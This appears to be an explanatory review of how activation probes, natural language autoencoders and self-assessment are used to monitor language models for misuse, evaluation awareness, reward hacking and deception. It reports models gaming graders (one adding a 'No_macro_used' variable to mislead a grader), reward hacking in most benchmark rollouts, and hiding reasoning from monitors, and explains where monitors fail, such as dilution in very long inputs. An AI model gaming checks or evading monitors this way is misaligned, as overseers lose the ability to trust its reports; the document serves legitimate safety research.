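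The rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. But in the blackmail evaluation, the NLA found less awareness than the model stated openly. Part of the gap may come from sampling only fifty tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the open statements did not mention a test, though, so the NLA can miss awareness that is plain in the text.

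No one can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered it away. They also made prompts from 11 evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a chatty request from someone with a new lab result. The measurement then fell or stayed the same, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

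These checks are encouraging, but they don't settle the question of style. The steering vector came from a prompt stating that the model was in a test, so the NLA's output may only have reflected an idea that the researchers had inserted. The realistic rewrites also changed the format of the prompts. The grader counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model could recognise the format of SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, without thinking that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, since a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

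### Checking the descriptions

An NLA, like a sparse autoencoder but unlike a linear probe, does not need a concept chosen in advance. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian speaker well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

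In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro its instructions prohibited and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". The descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never mentioned this.

The disadvantage is that the verbaliser is itself a language model, so its descriptions can contain made-up claims. A linear probe may measure the wrong thing, but it only computes a weighted sum, whereas the verbaliser could add conclusions that the activation does not contain. For example, its description of a text about Korean historical records included a specific source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. The researchers could establish this only for claims about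 the input text, because they have no way to check claims about what the model is thinking.

Editing a description of a model's activations can test whether the model uses the information in it. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two predicted activations to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

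NLAs also helped AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the models that score answers during training. Agents with an NLA could identify this hidden motive without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help. The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have inherited knowledge of the motive. An NLA for a later layer did not reveal the motive, so the choice of layer matters, as it does for probes.

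The computation required limits both the training and use of NLAs. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe can score every token with a tiny fraction of the computation. An auditor could therefore use an NLA on a few transcripts to find out what to look for, then train a probe to detect it across all the transcripts.

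### When less of the reasoning is visible

Most measurements of evaluation awareness have relied on models saying, usually in their chain of thought, that they suspect a test. This evidence becomes less useful as models write down less of their reasoning. Suppose one model suspects a test in 40 of 100 transcripts and says so in 20, while a later model suspects a test in 60 of 100 and says so in 6. Stated awareness falls even though actual awareness rises, so the later model's test results look more trustworthy than the earlier model's but are less trustworthy.

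In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks the underlying model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

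Losing visible reasoning would affect more than tests. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident, and visible reasoning can provide evidence in all three. The chain-of-thought judge that outperformed probes on models trained to lie also relied on it. Probes and NLAs become more valuable as visible reasoning declines, because activations remain available even when a model writes no reasoning. But the institute concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

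## How do probes perform as monitors in real use?

Google and Anthropic both use probes to detect misuse of their commercial models, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main attraction is low cost. Kramár and colleagues note that having a second model of similar ability check every conversation could double the cost of running the service. A probe needs only the activations that the first model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model, each with 4,096 activation values. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per value, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). Even a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

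Probes face harder conditions in real use than in most research tests. Inputs can be a hundred times longer than the training examples, and with millions of users, even a low false positive rate interrupts many harmless conversations. Developers have made good progress on both problems by changing how probes combine token scores and by pairing probes with language models. Most of this progress is in detecting harmful requests from users, and it is less clear that the same methods would detect a model's own bad intent.

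### Harmful requests in very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The probes read only the user's input, at one layer near the middle of the model. Security experts selected and labelled short requests for help with cyberattacks, most of them far below 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, the researchers combined short requests with the code of whole software projects to produce inputs of up to about a million tokens.

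A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 13.69% of the short harmful requests. It missed 99.13% of those inside very long inputs.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the evidence of a short harmful request, especially in a very long input. Suppose each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 5, and tokens of ordinary code score about 0. In a million-token input, the request adds 500 to the total score, which raises the average by only 0.0005. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the average for ordinary code also varies. If one project's code averages 0.01 and another's −0.01, that difference is 40 times the effect of the request.

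Using the highest token score avoids dilution, but in a million-token input, any single token can cause a false alarm. One probe that used maximum scores caught every harmful request in the long inputs but also flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages the scores in every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, a window inside the harmful request still scores 5. If an ordinary token scores 20 and its neighbours score 0, a window containing it scores only 2. A threshold of 3 therefore flags the request but not the stray token, while maximum pooling would rank the stray token above the request.

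The averages in the real probe are weighted. If the ten tokens have scores v₁ to v₁₀, the window's score is

(α₁v₁ + … + α₁₀v₁₀) / (α₁ + … + α₁₀)

where the probe computes each weight α from that token's activation. Before this step, a small neural network transforms every activation, so the probe is no longer linear. It missed 3.03% of the harmful requests in long inputs.

| Classifier | Missed, short requests | Missed, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
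|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Selected probe, windows of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The second row is still a linear probe. After each token, it updates a running score by averaging the old score with the new token's score, and it uses the highest value the running score reaches. This caught nearly all the harmful requests in long inputs, but raised the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 13.55%. The more complicated designs are therefore useful mainly because they catch these requests with fewer false alarms. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well as the selected design, but made training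 22 times as expensive.

The probe's design affected error much more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the best of the 100 on separate data lowered the overall error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the typical error ranged from 2.5% for the best design to 6.4% for the averaged linear probe. They also had a language model write and revise about 2,500 designs in an automated search. The resulting design used maximum scores in a similar way and closed about half of the gap between a standard attention probe and the best performance they thought possible.

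The overall error depends heavily on how one weights the different mistakes. Because attacks are very rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They weighted false alarms on harmless security questions two fifths as heavily as missed attacks. By this measure, the averaged linear probe had an error of 6.18%, although it missed nearly every harmful request in the long inputs. The moving-average version had a higher error, 8.63%, because of its false alarms. A developer more worried about a single successful attack would rank the two probes differently.

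Determined users could still get past every classifier that Kramár and colleagues tested, including the language models.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade handles most cases with a classifier that needs little compute and the rest with one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model, which decides.

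A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on how many inputs it sends to Flash. If the inputs are of similar length, it sends about 2% of them.

Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more eventually increased the error, apparently because the probe was more reliable than Flash on inputs with extreme scores. The error bars overlap for most of these comparisons, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The saving is much larger and does not depend on small differences in error.

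The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini. The published error rates come from prepared test sets, some of which include real traffic with personal information removed. These rates do not show what share of alarms in live use is correct.

### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a cascade to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores the whole exchange as the model writes its answer, so it can interrupt a harmful answer partway through. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads every layer of the model, which worked better than reading fewer layers.

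Training a probe to score unfinished answers is a problem because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question, but only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards assigning the harmless opening a 0.5 probability of harm.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced this conflict by giving each position in an exchange a weight proportional to

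e^(z/τ)

where z is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. A position that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much in training as one that scores −3. The harmful part of the exchange dominates, and the opening can keep its low score. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises any position where the probe confidently predicts harm. This is useful because one false alarm is enough to block the rest of the answer.

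When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The final score combines both:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe uses somewhat different evidence. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, which is another reason not to let it block users by itself.

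In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, which cleared about 99% of them, so the complete system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. If the probe had blocked every exchange it sent on, it would have interrupted about one in 18.

The 0.05% figure is an upper limit on the share of all traffic that the system wrongly flagged, not a false positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful. Measuring how many harmful exchanges the system missed requires deliberate testing rather than traffic data. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the system, testers found one serious weakness but no method that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions.

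The complete system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to check every exchange with a single text classifier. An earlier cascade, with a small language model as its first stage, had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4, partly through more efficient models. Its first stage still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed all traffic. Replacing that stage with a probe, along with other changes, reduced compute by another factor of about eight. The complete system flagged a slightly larger share of traffic than the earlier cascade's 0.036%.

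Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyberattacks. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new cyber probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6. They said Anthropic might begin blocking malicious traffic in real time, and that this would make legitimate research and some defensive work harder. By June, Anthropic was using a probe followed by a text classifier to guard Claude Fable 5. When the system flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

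To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added variations that imitated likely attempts to evade the safeguards, and then repeatedly added attacks written by automated testers. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. They took an average of 27 turns, which could matter if a model gives useful help in the early turns. Every run was an attempt to write an attack, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

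False alarms have been a continuing problem. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, the model's safeguards blocked significantly less defensive work than Fable 5's but more than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic had kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the probe.

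Anthropic also uses linear probes to choose which conversations to study. For Fable 5.1, it used them to sample conversations about finding vulnerabilities, and a language model then graded the sample. This makes it practical to study rare kinds of traffic, but conversations the probes miss never enter the sample, so other methods have to find them.

One such method is self-assessment, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduced at Anthropic in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Like a probe, this reuses work the model has already done, because the keys and values for the conversation are still in memory. The only extra computation is for the instruction and a few tokens of output. With its false positive rate held at 1% on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment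 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those that most needed human review.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence, reporting that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Self-assessment also gives a reason for each judgment, which a probe does not. Probes need less compute and can score every token as the model writes it, so the two methods complement each other.

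### Probes for reward hacking

Some monitors look for misbehaviour by the model rather than by the user. Reward hacking is a natural target because it arises from ordinary training. A program that scores a model's work can only approximate what the developers want, so if an agent gets a high score by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the program, training strengthens that behaviour just as it would an honest solution.

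Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting reward hacking in AI agents. The researchers studied three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task). They used simple synthetic examples of code to compute a difference-of-means direction that accompanies reward hacking. They report that their probes generalise well beyond the training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the chain of thought. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these conclusions.

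Goodfire's broad definition of reward hacking includes recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently. Copying against instructions is clearly cheating, but a careful programmer might think about what hidden tests would check without cheating. A rate of 96% on this definition doesn't mean that a model cheated in the everyday sense on nearly every task.

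High rates of reward hacking also make high precision easy to achieve. If 96% of rollouts contain reward hacking, a monitor that flags every rollout has 96% precision. The false positive rate is more informative, but it has to be measured on honest rollouts, and few are available when hacking is this common. When a probe flags a rollout that a text monitor does not, a third source of evidence is needed to determine which is right.

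*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tunes three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary examples, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. It trains the monitor to distinguish the versions fine-tuned on only one kind of example, then tests it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures containing 5, 10, 50 or 90% reward hacking. This is a useful test of whether a monitor works on models outside its training data. But the two versions used to train the monitor may also differ in style and in the kinds of task they learned from, so a monitor could separate them without detecting reward hacking itself.

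### Does the model know that it is cheating?

Goodfire argues that models "know" when they are reward hacking. To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked at the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One describes computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test instead of in ordinary use. Another describes an image-processing system that hid information in its output to use later.

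These texts are good evidence that the direction represents more than a quirk of the synthetic code. But, as with the story about the man who lies to the police, the model was only reading about the behaviour. The activations of an agent honestly repairing a faulty scoring program might also project strongly onto the direction, because the task involves ways of cheating.

A better test would keep the task the same and vary both what the agent does and what the user permits. Three explanations of the signal then predict different readings:

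| What the agent does | Signal for the kind of task | Signal for the shortcut | Signal for knowing that it is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | High | Low | Low |
| Takes a shortcut that the user permits | High | High | Low |
| Takes a shortcut that the user forbids | High | High | High |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most important. The agent writes the same code in both, so the code cannot cause a difference in the readings. The words forbidding the shortcut still could, so the test should also include agents that are told not to take the shortcut and obey.

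*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also separates some of these possibilities, using three directions that track whether the model represents a solution as correct, what score it predicts for the solution, and whether it reasons about exploiting the scoring. Representing a solution as wrong but likely to score well is closer to knowing about the cheating than merely representing the topic. The paper reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, so the probe cannot simply detect an exploit that the model has just written. It also takes its labels from the same tasks and solutions throughout training, so a change in the mix of tasks cannot explain a change in the labels.

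How much this matters depends on how developers use the probe's output. Goodfire suggests using probes to find broken training environments and impossible tasks, which developers can then fix. A probe that detects only the kind of task might be enough for that, since a person would inspect the environment anyway. Stopping an agent mid-task requires better evidence that it is actually cheating. Using the probe's output as a penalty during training is harder still, since Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training.

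### Harmful requests and bad intentions

A harmful request is easier to label than a model's bad intent because most of the evidence is in the text. Security experts labeling data for the Gemini probes could read a request and decide whether it asked for help with an attack. Cooney and colleagues found, using models they had trained to lie, that labeling a lie also requires evidence of what the model believes. Reward hacking falls in between because an expert can often tell from the code that an agent has exploited the scoring program, but not whether the model represented this as cheating.

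This difference also affects how accurate the probe has to be. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the first stage sends on traffic that it flags as "cyber related", and the text classifier then helps decide what to block. A probe that detects only the topic can still be useful there. A deception probe that detected only the topic would flag honest conversations about fraud. If the only evidence of deception were inside the model, a language model reading the transcript could not correct those errors. Self-assessment has a similar limitation. Claude can judge a user's request without revealing anything about its own goals, but a model with a hidden goal might lie when asked about it.

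Harmful requests can also be hard to label because a defender and an attacker may ask the same question about a software flaw. The selected Gemini probe flagged 6.71% of short, harmless security questions, compared with 0.7% of other short, harmless inputs. Using a language model instead did not solve the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.09% of the security questions.

Developers can settle some of these cases by choosing a policy. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but kept blocking the same work on compiled programs, where it more often helps attackers. Anthropic could then change the labels on the newly allowed requests from harmful to acceptable. To label data correctly for a deception probe, however, developers have to find out whether the model believes what it says, which they can't decide by policy.
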